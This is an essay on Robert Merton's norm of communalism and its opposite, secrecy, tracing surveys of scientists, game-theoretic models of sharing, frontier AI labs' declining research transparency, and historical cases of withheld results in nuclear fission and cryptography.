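# Merton's Norm of Communalism and Secrecy in AI and AI Safety Research

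## What is Merton's norm of communalism?

Communalism is the norm that scientific findings belong to the scientific community, so scientists have a duty to communicate what they find. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton, who called it "communism", described it in 1942 as one of four norms he thought scientists feel bound by. He treated secrecy as its opposite.

The norm is now debated in artificial intelligence. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, withhold much of their research. This includes both capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and safety research, which aims to make them behave as intended or to limit the harm they can do. Some of this secrecy is commercial, but some researchers in AI safety and in biology hold back results that they regard as infohazards, meaning true information whose spread may cause harm or enable someone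 to cause it. Much of the debate concerns dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

### Merton's essay

Merton's *The Normative Structure of Science* first appeared in 1942 under another title, in a journal that *States of Secrecy* (Vermeir and Margócsy, 2012) describes as anti-fascist. Science in Germany was then under political control. Merton quotes the German physicist Johannes Stark's claim that nearly all the great discoverers in physics had been Aryans, and a passage in which the Nazi education minister, Bernhard Rust, defended the removal of scholars as political enemies. Merton thought such attacks had forced scientists to explain what their institution was for and what sort of society it needed. He answered provisionally that it needed a democratic one, though he granted that the Medici, Louis XIV and Peter the Great had all sponsored scientific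 academies.

Merton named the goal of science as "the extension of certified knowledge", meaning logically consistent statements of regularities that evidence has confirmed, which are in effect predictions. Technical rules follow from this goal, such as the rule that evidence must be adequate and reliable, and so do moral rules. Scientists obey the moral rules partly because they work and partly because they believe them right. Nobody had written these rules down as a code, so Merton inferred them from scientists' habits, their writings about the scientific spirit, and their indignation when a colleague broke a rule. By this method, a norm can exist even though some scientists break it, and other scientists' anger at a breach is evidence that it does.

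Under universalism, scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria and ignore the race, nationality, religion or class of whoever makes it. Merton's example is that a Nuremberg decree cannot invalidate the Haber process, the method of making ammonia that a German chemist of Jewish descent invented. Under the same norm, scientific careers are open to anyone competent.

Merton attributed disinterestedness to the institution of science rather than to scientists' characters. He saw no good evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. He argued that the institution demands disinterested work and punishes departures from it, so even a scientist with ordinary motives has an interest in complying.

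Organized skepticism means that the scientific community scrutinizes claims before accepting them. Scientists suspend judgment and test beliefs, including those others hold sacred, against evidence and logic. Merton expected this to bring them into conflict with religious, economic and political groups, and he thought that by his own day churches had become less significant opponents than the economic and political groups.

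### Findings as common property

Merton put "communism" in quotation marks and explained that he meant it in a nontechnical sense, as common ownership of goods. Because scientists build on what others found before them, he argued, their discoveries are a common heritage that belongs to the community. Boyle's law bears Boyle's name, but neither Boyle nor his heirs acquired any special right to use it or to decide who else could. A scientist can claim only recognition and esteem as property, roughly in proportion to the importance of the contribution. Merton used this to explain why scientists quarrel so bitterly over who discovered something first, since their claim to recognition depends on it.

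Common ownership brings a duty to communicate. "Secrecy is the antithesis of this norm", Merton wrote, and scientists honor it by communicating fully and openly. He cited the French naturalist Réaumur, whose critics had found it strange that he published trade secrets about making steel. Réaumur responded by asking whether discoveries are so completely our own that the public has no right to them.

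Merton's test case was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist who left much of his work unpublished. Cavendish was not withholding results for money or advantage, and Merton allowed that he may simply have been modest. Merton wrote that people admire Cavendish for his talent and perhaps for his modesty, but that under the rules of science as an institution the modesty was "seriously misplaced". The novelist Aldous Huxley had called such a man selfish and anti-social, and Merton took those words as a sign that Cavendish had broken a real rule. He concluded that scientists condemn suppressing a discovery even when doing so "serves no ulterior motive", so a scientist cannot excuse silence merely by showing that he gained nothing from it.

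The motive for secrecy that worried Merton was profit. He thought the norm was incompatible with treating technology as private property, because a patent gives its owner the exclusive right to use an invention and, often, to leave it unused. He quoted an 1897 American court ruling, in a case against the American Bell Telephone Company, that an inventor may withhold knowledge of an invention from the public. Some scientists, including Einstein and the physicist Robert Millikan, responded by taking out patents, which Merton read as a defensive step to keep the work available for public use. The engineer Vannevar Bush urged scientists to promote new businesses, and the British physicist J. D. Bernal advocated socialism.

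Patents and secrecy violate different parts of the norm, though Merton did not distinguish them. A modern patent requires the inventor to describe the invention publicly, so other scientists can learn from it even if they may not use it freely. A trade secret prevents others from both using the invention and learning from it. Vermeir and Margócsy, drawing on the historian Mario Biagioli, date the routine disclosure of patented inventions to the period after the American and French revolutions.

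Merton's passage on secrecy does not discuss findings that could hurt people. He considered silence out of modesty and silence for gain, but not what a scientist should do with a discovery that would help someone build a weapon. In a footnote he added after the war, he observed that the explosion at Hiroshima had jarred many more scientists into awareness of the social consequences of their work. But he attached the note to his opening remarks about scientists' place in society and added nothing similar to the passage on secrecy, even though physicists had built the bomb under strict wartime secrecy. He seems to have left open whether scientists may withhold dangerous results, since none of his examples resembles that case, though someone who opposes withholding them can point to his words about ulterior motives.

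### Why the norms need each other

Communalism also supports the other norms, and this part of Merton's argument does not depend on any view about property. If a researcher announces a result but keeps the data and method private, other researchers have to take the result on trust, which organized skepticism forbids. Secrecy also undermines universalism, because scientists are likely to judge a claim that nobody can test by the reputation of whoever made it.

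Merton used the same access to explain honesty in science. He believed that the history of science contained virtually no fraud, and he credited this to "rigorous policing" by fellow experts who can verify scientists' results. He conceded that competition for priority gives scientists reasons to cheat, but he thought they had little opportunity. He expected more abuse where the audience is the lay public, who usually cannot tell genuine scientific claims from spurious ones, and where qualified peers have lost effective control.

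Merton's belief about fraud now looks too optimistic. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* summarizes a meta-analysis by Daniele Fanelli in which over 14 percent of scientists said they had witnessed serious misconduct by colleagues, and as many as 72 percent reported seeing questionable research practices. These figures make it hard to believe that publication alone keeps scientists honest, but they do not refute the argument about policing. Peers may check less than Merton supposed, or they may often lack the material needed to check each other's work.

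### From "communism" to CUDOS

Merton's essay called the norm "communism" and used neither the word "communalism" nor the acronym CUDOS. Many scientists prefer "communality" or "communalism" because of the political and economic connotations of "communism", according to *Merton's norms and the Scientific Ethos*, a set of teaching notes from the research-transparency initiative BITSS. Philosophers who study the norm still often write "the communist norm".

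CUDOS, which sounds like "kudos", is an acronym for the norms, but writers disagree about what the O stands for. In *Suggestions to Improve the Comprehensibility of Current Definitions of Scientific Authorship*, the letters stand for communism, universalism, disinterestedness and organized skepticism, which supplies both the O and the S. Other writers use the O for originality, which they count as a separate norm. *Interpreting "altmetrics"* (2015) traces that addition to a 2000 work by John Ziman, and explains originality as the requirement that a scientific claim contribute something new, whether a problem, a method, data or a theory. Merton mentioned originality in the 1942 essay only as the source of priority disputes.

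### What scientists endorse and what they do

People can widely accept a norm that describes their behavior poorly. Vermeir and Margócsy open their history with the quip that the study of scientific secrecy began with the statement that it did not exist. This is a little unfair to Merton, who discussed both Cavendish and the patent system. They have a stronger objection to his approving quotation of Bernal's view that modern science grew up as people rejected the ideal of secrecy. Historians have since found a good deal of secrecy in that period. Artisans guarded craft secrets, and the Spanish empire withheld knowledge to protect its monopoly on transatlantic trade.

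The sociologist Ian Mitroff suggested that some secrecy may follow a norm of its own. During the Apollo lunar missions, he studied 42 prominent scientists who worked on the moon rocks. In *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), he proposed that each of Merton's norms has an opposite that scientists also respect. The opposite of universalism is particularism, by which an author's standing affects how others judge the work. Disinterestedness is opposed by interestedness, and organized skepticism by organized dogmatism. The counter-norm to communism is "solitariness". Under this norm, as Penn State's *Scientific norms and counter-norms* (2023) reproduces it from Mitroff's list, scientists' property rights extend to protective control over what happens to their discoveries, and secrecy becomes "a necessary moral act". Mitroff thought that science needs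 both sets of norms, and that the tension between them may even be necessary to its rationality.

His interviews give this idea uneven support. Mitroff explained in *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* that his central question was whether some scientists clung to pet theories about the moon despite the new data. He interviewed each scientist four times, between missions, and nearly all of them laughed at the notion of the dispassionate observer. "The disinterested scientist is a myth", one told him. Several argued that nobody would have the energy to do the work without commitment, although Mitroff granted that many such reasons might be rationalizations. The interviews are good evidence about disinterestedness but weaker evidence about whether scientists approve of secrecy.

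*Sharing in Science* (American Scientist, 2002) comes closer to that question with a survey of 1,820 members of university genetics departments. Of these, 49 percent agreed completely and 42 percent agreed somewhat that scientists should share their results freely with all peers. People often cite the combined 91 percent as proof that scientists hold the norm. Yet 51 percent also agreed, completely or somewhat, that scientists should keep their newest findings secret to protect their priority, so at least 42 percent must have agreed with both statements. This looks much more like Mitroff's pair of competing norms than like a single norm that scientists sometimes violate.

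The two answers may be compatible, because a geneticist can believe in sharing everything eventually and still keep quiet until the paper is out. Merton set no deadline for communication. About 30 percent of the respondents had withheld results from other academics before publication at least once in the previous three years. But some withholding also happens after publication. According to the Harvard Gazette (2002), 47 percent of geneticists who had asked other faculty for information, data or materials behind published findings had been refused at least once in three years. Only 12 percent of geneticists said they had refused such a request. The gap could arise because a few people refuse often, or because some respondents forget or conceal their own refusals.

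The largest of these surveys found the same gap between how scientists see themselves and how they see others. In *Normative dissonance in science*, Anderson, Martinson and De Vries (2007) asked 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health how far they agreed with the norms, how far they followed them, and how far they thought other scientists did. As the psychologist Brian Nosek recounted in Science Editor's *Keynote Address* (2020), a substantial majority said that they endorsed and followed the norms, and an equally substantial majority thought that the research community routinely abandons them. On average, the respondents rated other scientists' behavior as closer to the counter-norms, which include secrecy, than to the norms.

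The two reports cannot both be accurate, because if most scientists follow the norms, so do most of their colleagues. People probably flatter themselves in surveys and remember the colleague who refused them data better than the many who sent it. The survey measures beliefs about other scientists' conduct, and such beliefs can do harm even when mistaken. In the genetics survey, 28 percent of those who withheld results said an important reason was that they did not expect others to reciprocate.

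Support for the norm also varies with the question asked. In *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, only a small majority of researchers showed commitment to communalism when asked about specific practices. An earlier study of British academics by Bruce Macfarlane and Ming Cheng found support for communism alongside a tendency toward secretiveness, according to the summary in *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists*. The philosopher Remco Heesen nonetheless cites that study, together with the genetics survey, as confirmation that over 90 percent of scientists recognize the norm, and adds that most consistently conform to it. The claim about recognition is well supported, but the claim about conformity holds only if we leave aside what scientists do before they publish.

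Money explains only part of the secrecy. Among geneticists with no ties to industry, 12 percent said they usually or always held back unpublished information at professional conferences, compared with 19 percent of those who stood to gain personally from such ties. Of those who had withheld results, 21 percent called agreements with industry sponsors a very important reason, while 67 percent said the same of protecting their own ability to publish and 75 percent of protecting their students'. Their fear had some basis, since 35 percent of geneticists who had shared results early reported that someone had then beaten them to publication. By a custom called the priority rule, the first scientist to publish a result gets all the credit for it, which is a reason to publish quickly but also to say nothing until then. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, disagrees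 with the philosopher Michael Strevens about whether that rule alone can sustain sharing.

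## Why do AI companies keep research secret, and who objects?

AI companies compete for customers as well as credit, yet for years many published much of what they found. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Fortune (2015) observed that companies often shared their AI work in research papers, even though commercial interests ultimately guided that work. OpenAI was then a non-profit that wanted to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest, and it promised in its launch announcement to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and to share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015).

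In an early statement of its mission, OpenAI wrote, "We will not keep information private for private benefit", but said it expected eventually to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. This policy was compatible with the norm as Merton described it, since he had not discussed dangerous results.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI still gave only safety and security as reasons for expecting to publish less in future. It was publishing most of its research at the time, and it thought that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. The programmer Simon Willison compared successive versions of OpenAI's mission statement and found that in the same year the company had deleted a sentence about wanting to share its plans and capabilities openly.

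Competition became a stated reason for secrecy in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave detailed exam and benchmark scores for the company's language model GPT-4, including a simulated bar exam score around the top tenth of test takers. But OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It did not explain how much each reason mattered. Most of these details would help only an organization that could afford to train a comparable model, so a safety argument for withholding them has to rest mainly on slowing other developers. A company that cared only about its market position would also want to slow them, so outsiders cannot determine the motive from the decision alone.

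OpenAI also published results in that report without the information needed to check them. Its researchers had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. They published the form of the equation, L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss, C is computing power, and a, b and c are constants, but not the constants' values. They also scaled the graph so that GPT-4's computing power equals 1. Readers can see that the prediction worked but not how much computing power GPT-4 took. The researchers also checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data and found that parts of one benchmark had, but nobody outside the company could repeat that check without the data.

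This has an old precedent. Heesen recounts that when Galileo saw Saturn as a "triple star" in 1610, he announced it in an anagram, which secured his priority without revealing to his rivals what he had seen.

OpenAI's position on patents has changed less. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledged to use its patents only defensively, provided that the other party does not threaten it with claims or harm it or its users. This is narrower than sharing them with the world, though a patent still makes the invention public. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), set out five new principles and promised to be transparent about when, how and why they change. None of the principles commits the company to publishing research.

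Google DeepMind had a long tradition of open research, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its rules on publishing. The report cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). To keep a competitive edge, DeepMind now required several approvals before publication and held certain papers for six months, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The wait applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" now. Google researchers published the transformer, a model design, in 2017, and OpenAI later used it for GPT-4.

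A six-month wait does not clearly break Merton's norm, which has no deadline. A paper that never wins approval is a plainer breach.

### How much do they publish now?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile each year, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, risks and economic impact. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from the method, because the researchers revised their criteria and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. But Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18, and a few of the changes are clear without the scores. Meta published no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4, and Google published its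 report on Gemini 2.5 late.

The index covers much more than communalism. For example, ten of the thirteen companies disclosed none of the key information about their environmental impact, which is more a failure of public accountability than a refusal to share scientific findings. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so commercial pressure does not force every company into secrecy, but IBM is not competing to train the most capable models.

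Companies produced over 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, and the most capable models are now the least transparent, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of the most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders can still estimate the computing power used.

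A July 2026 preprint covers 317 AI "unicorns", private startups worth at least a billion dollars. More than half had never led a research paper, and OpenAI alone had nearly 40 percent of the citations. The count omits Google and Meta, as well as the blog posts and technical reports where frontier labs now describe much of their work. It also cannot distinguish companies that hide their research from those that do hardly any. The preprint is good evidence that most of these startups contribute little to the scientific literature, but weak evidence of how much the frontier labs withhold.

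Safety research is a partial exception to the trend. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for work on AI safety and reliability than any of the major American universities it compared them with. This fits what OpenAI expected in its charter. However, citations measure the influence of what companies publish, so a lab could lead this ranking while withholding its least flattering results.

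Chinese companies have also gone against the trend by releasing the strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Other researchers can then run, study and modify these models, which satisfies much of Merton's norm. But the weights do not reveal the data or the method that produced them. Stanford HAI describes DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the most influential open developers, as "quite opaque" about their practices.

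### When does a rival gain by sharing?

The models Strevens and Heesen built to explain why scientists share also help explain why companies do not. *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (Strevens 2017) argues that teams racing for the same discovery could all benefit from an agreement to share. As Heesen reconstructs the argument, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which all the teams do better if they all share, but each has a reason not to. On this view, scientists need the norm of communalism because it holds them to the agreement.

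Whether the leading team has reason to share depends partly on how much its rival would gain. Suppose the leader works three times as fast as its only rival, which gives it a 75 percent chance of finishing first. If sharing doubles both teams' speed, its chance is still 75 percent and the result arrives sooner. But a team that is behind usually has more to learn. If sharing doubles only the slower team's speed, the leader's chance falls to 60 percent and it has good reason to refuse. Strevens also allowed for the possibility that nobody succeeds, so a leader might accept worse odds against its rival if sharing made it more likely that someone would succeed. Frontier labs seem confident that they can keep improving their models alone, so this argument probably does not persuade them.

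Heesen doubts that scientists need an agreement at all. Most large discoveries have smaller steps that are worth publishing, and a scientist who publishes a step gets credit for it immediately, but rivals no longer have to work it out for themselves. In Heesen's model, competitors complete stages in a fixed order, and each stage takes a random amount of time. Whoever completes a stage can publish it for credit or hide it to get a head start on the next. He proved that competitors who care only about credit will publish every stage, provided that early stages earn at least as much credit as later ones relative to their difficulty.

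In a simple example, two equally fast rivals, A and B, compete to complete two equally hard stages worth 100 points in total. Working alone, each rival would take one time unit on average to complete a stage. If both publish, each has an even chance of winning each stage, so each expects 50 points, however the points are divided between the stages.

Suppose now that the last stage is worth 90 points, and that A withholds while B publishes. Half the time, B completes the first stage first, publishes it and takes 10 points. They then race for the remaining 90, so A expects 45. The other half of the time, A is first and withholds the result. A then has an even chance of completing the last stage before B completes the first. If A does, A publishes everything and takes all 100 points. If B catches up, B publishes the first stage and A expects 45 again. A therefore expects 72.5 points in this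 half, the average of 100 and 45. Averaging that with the 45 from the other half gives A 58.75 points and B 41.25.

| A's expected points | B publishes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes | 50 | 41.25 |
| A withholds | 58.75 | 50 |

A does better by withholding, whether or not B publishes. The same is true for B, so both withhold. Each then expects 50 points, the same as if both had published, so the secrecy harms only the people waiting for the result. They can expect it after 1.25 time units instead of 1.0, because the rivals sometimes both work through the first stage.

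If a rival publishes, withholding becomes the better strategy once the last stage carries more than two-thirds of the reward. If the stages were worth 50 points each, A would expect only 43.75 points by withholding.

AI products may well be past that threshold. A company earns little directly from a paper about a training method, but it can earn billions from a model that customers prefer. Google published the transformer, and according to an account quoted by Slashdot, investors later worried that it had ceded its early lead to OpenAI. Heesen gives a similar example from the history of the laser. The physicists Schawlow and Townes published the theoretical idea, which spurred on other teams, and seem to have lost the race to build a working laser partly for that reason.

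Heesen's model fits AI companies only loosely, though. In the model, the first to publish gets all the credit for a stage, while several AI companies can sell similar products at the same time. AI development has no obvious last stage, and employees who change jobs take ideas with them, which shortens the head start a company gets from secrecy. Publishing also helps companies recruit researchers who care about their reputations. So the example mainly explains why a company would withhold work that is close to a product. It may also help explain why labs publish safety research more freely, if that research gives competitors less of an advantage.

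### Who invokes the norm?

Heesen proposed testing his account against Strevens's by looking at who complains. If secrecy breaks an agreement among competitors, as Strevens holds, direct competitors should object most. On Heesen's account, these competitors benefit from a rival's secrecy, while people working on neighboring projects lose out.

In AI, the complaints come largely from people in the industry who work outside the frontier labs. The Next Web reported that the chief executive of Iris.ai, a European AI startup, warned that DeepMind's restrictions would stifle innovation. In June 2026, The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the AI companies Databricks and Perplexity, wants academics to publish more research openly because frontier companies are publishing less. This is only weak support for Heesen, since a frontier lab with its own secrets could hardly complain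 about a competitor's.

Yann LeCun is harder to classify. In May 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he argued that research does not count as science if the researcher never publishes it. He made the argument in an exchange with Elon Musk, in which he also mocked Musk's attempt to recruit researchers to his AI company, xAI. Musk asked what science LeCun had done in the past five years. LeCun answered that he had published more than 80 technical papers since January 2022, and Musk replied that this was nothing. LeCun returned to the subject in a 2026 dialogue in the journal *Daedalus*.

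Musk's reply does not address that argument, though he may have meant that papers matter little compared with working technology. Both men's companies have inconsistent records. Musk co-chaired OpenAI when it promised to publish, but his company xAI scored 14 out of 100 in the 2025 transparency index, one of the lowest scores ever. Meta's score had halved by then.

*To be Scientific is to be Communist* (Bright and Heesen, 2023) gives a fuller philosophical defense of LeCun's claim. It tentatively proposes that science is distinguished from other inquiry by a social norm that scientists uphold, communalism, which opens work to scrutiny by others. Bright and Heesen argue that success in finding the truth cannot be what sets science apart. Phlogiston theory was wrong but still scientific, and so is an experiment that finds no effect. People also form many accurate beliefs, such as beliefs about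 the colors of objects in a room, that nobody would call scientific. On this view, even good research is not science if a company keeps it to itself.

Bright and Heesen say openly that they wanted a definition that would let them criticize commercial research. Much of their evidence comes from industries such as pharmaceuticals and tobacco, where companies published selectively and misled the public about harm. They say companies may withhold results to stay ahead in a race to develop a product, to protect a production process, or to hide information that would make the company look bad. The history of tobacco research is weak evidence against a lab that conceals its training method to stay ahead of competitors, because concealing the method doesn't mislead anyone about whether the model is safe. That history would be much more relevant if a lab hid test results showing that its model was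 dangerous.

Some critics object to what researchers claim in public. In *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024), Patrick Altmeyer and colleagues examined claims about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across the full range of mental tasks. Some researchers had treated patterns inside language models that track facts about the world as signs of such intelligence. Altmeyer's team found comparable patterns in far simpler models that nobody considers intelligent, and urged academics to interpret such results more cautiously. They were objecting to one kind of evidence, not predicting how capable AI will become. Secrecy makes the problem worse because outsiders cannot look for such patterns in a model without its weights. They can still test what a released model does, so they can check many claims about capabilities without full disclosure.

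The computer scientist Mohamed Abdalla replies to all these critics that advancing science is not a company's job. I think this largely answers LeCun. Even if unpublished research is not science, a company that never set out to do science hasn't broken any promise to scientists. The reply works less well for OpenAI, which began as a research institution intending to publish. It also fails when a company wants the public to trust its claims about a product as though other scientists had checked them.

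A study of health startups, reported by Healthcare Dive, argued that when a product will affect patients' health, showing data confidentially to investors or regulators cannot replace open scrutiny by scientists. The researchers did not, however, want startups to divert excessive resources to peer-reviewed papers. The same objection to confidential disclosure could be made to OpenAI's 2023 plan to give further technical details of GPT-4 to selected third parties.

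Abdalla's reply also assumes that somebody else can do the science. Universities are the obvious candidates, but they now build few of the notable models, so academics depend on what the companies choose to tell them about how the most capable systems work.

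## What happened when scientists withheld dangerous results?

Three years before Merton's essay appeared, nuclear physicists had to decide whether to publish dangerous results. Cryptographers and biologists later faced the same decision. Some of these scientists kept results secret for a while, but it is often hard to show that the secrecy prevented harm.

### Nuclear fission

According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1935, when there was still little to hide, that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He patented his idea for a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to make the patent secret. Leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and suspected him of wanting money.

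Szilard heard about fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in New York in January 1939. If each fission released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, a bomb might be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

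On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if they found that fission releases neutrons. By Weart's account, the letter was more tentative. Szilard wrote that he might send a cable in some weeks if the New York physicists agreed on any steps. He sent no cable, and in March the French team published that finding.

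The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to delay printing. At the end of March, Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf sent the French a fuller plan. Authors would still submit papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

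Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, but his team also had practical reasons. They doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, expected the manuscripts to leak, and needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power. They had also learned of an American news release about similar work in Washington, and a later release wrongly treated their own result as confirming that work. Smyth's official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, gives a different reason, which is that Joliot apparently refused because the *Physical Review* had printed a letter sent in before all the Americans joined. On either account, the French thought the Americans were already publishing. The pact to stay silent faced the same difficulty as the agreement to share that Strevens's teams need, because a team that kept its word could lose to one that did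 not.

In April the French team published an estimate of the number of neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office about it, which is why Weart considers the failure of Szilard's plan disastrous. But the same paper led the physicist George Thomson to warn the British government, so silence would probably have delayed Germany's enemies too. The American and French teams had been learning from each other's papers. Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot's collaborators, called this "a kind of collaboration by publication" in an interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, and said it ended around September 1939, when war broke out.

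Scientists in Britain, France and Germany then stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. In February 1940, Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors. He also asked the government's uranium committee to consider paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet established their reputations. An admiral who attended one of the committee's meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

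In 1940, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors proposing that they send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee would circulate sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected these papers to be published eventually, with their original dates to preserve the authors' priority and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Smyth dates the proposal to April and Weart to about June. Participation was voluntary, but the editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed about fission. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

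#### Did the silence mislead Germany?

The best-known success of this secrecy came shortly before Breit's committee. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which would determine whether graphite, a form of carbon, was suitable for a reactor. The result was favorable. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish it, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, asked him to. Later that year German scientists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart suggests that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

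Fermi's silence may have kept the Germans from noticing their error, though it did not cause it. If they had seen his figure, they would have had good reason to repeat their measurement. But the historian Mark Walker has argued that German army officials understood that sufficiently pure graphite might work, and preferred heavy water because of the cost. If he is right, the secret figure mattered much less. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have been a long way from a bomb. The silence may also have hurt the Allies, because British scientists too regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Secrecy seems to have denied Germany a useful correction, but it would be too strong to say that it stopped the German program.

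Withholding results can also reveal that there is something to hide. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak published a discovery about fission in the *Physical Review*, which the bookseller Ptak describes as of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists. When Flerov searched Western journals for responses in 1942, he found that papers on fission had stopped appearing. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, though his letter may have mattered less than it appears because Soviet intelligence already had reports of British work. The censorship was also public knowledge, since Time magazine reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

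### Cryptography

Fission experiments needed rare skills and equipment, which limited who could repeat them. Cryptographic discoveries are harder to contain because they may need only a good idea. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Researchers at the British intelligence agency GCHQ worked out such methods in the early 1970s and called them "non-secret encryption", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, unaware of this work, published the idea from Stanford in 1976.

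GCHQ was about six years ahead of Diffie and Hellman on public-key cryptography but kept its work secret until 1997. By then, Diffie and Hellman had received the credit and their method had become a basis for secure online banking and shopping, so the secrecy only hid the fact that GCHQ had been first.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, worried about this open research. In 1977 an NSA employee named Meyer wrote to the engineering society IEEE, saying that a symposium on cryptography might break export law. The IEEE went ahead, though professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would back them legally. The government took no action. Whether the agency was behind the letter is still disputed. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) recounts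 that the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress scholarly work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

Hellman had tried to avoid interfering with the agency's work, but its staff would not tell him which areas of research to avoid. This is a general difficulty with voluntary restraint, because an agency that names the dangerous topics reveals something about what it knows.

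Around 1980, according to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, the NSA sought and obtained an agreement that researchers would show it their papers before publication. Researchers could decline to take part. George Davida, a computer scientist whose encryption device the government had briefly placed under a secrecy order, served on the panel that recommended the system and dissented. Unlike the physicists of 1940, many cryptographers did not share the censor's view of the danger, and they saw privacy and commerce as reasons to publish. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists NSA review of material for open meetings among the practices that had caused conflict between academic and government cryptographers. Open research continued anyway. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much this hindered the intelligence agencies,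 because the agencies do not publish what they failed to intercept.

#### The unexplained seeds

Another NSA secret aroused suspicion even though it concealed nothing dangerous. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign and encrypt data. Each curve came from a "seed", an arbitrary starting number that a fixed procedure converted into part of the curve's definition. The NSA had supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve that only it knew how to break.

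The suspicion had some basis. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA did insert such a backdoor in a different standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The usual story about the seeds was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made them from a joke phrase about himself and a colleague and then forgotten the wording, but nobody could find the phrase.

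In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic, using the company's AI model Claude, found that the seeds had come from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer, reproduced the result with his own program. Valsorda (2026) explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that one hypothetical attack would have required the NSA to choose freely among about 2^70 seeds to find a weak curve. Even if the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 usable seeds that followed, it would have had only about 2^30 choices (roughly a billion), far too few for the attack. The generator also produced about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody has explained why the NSA left out the others.

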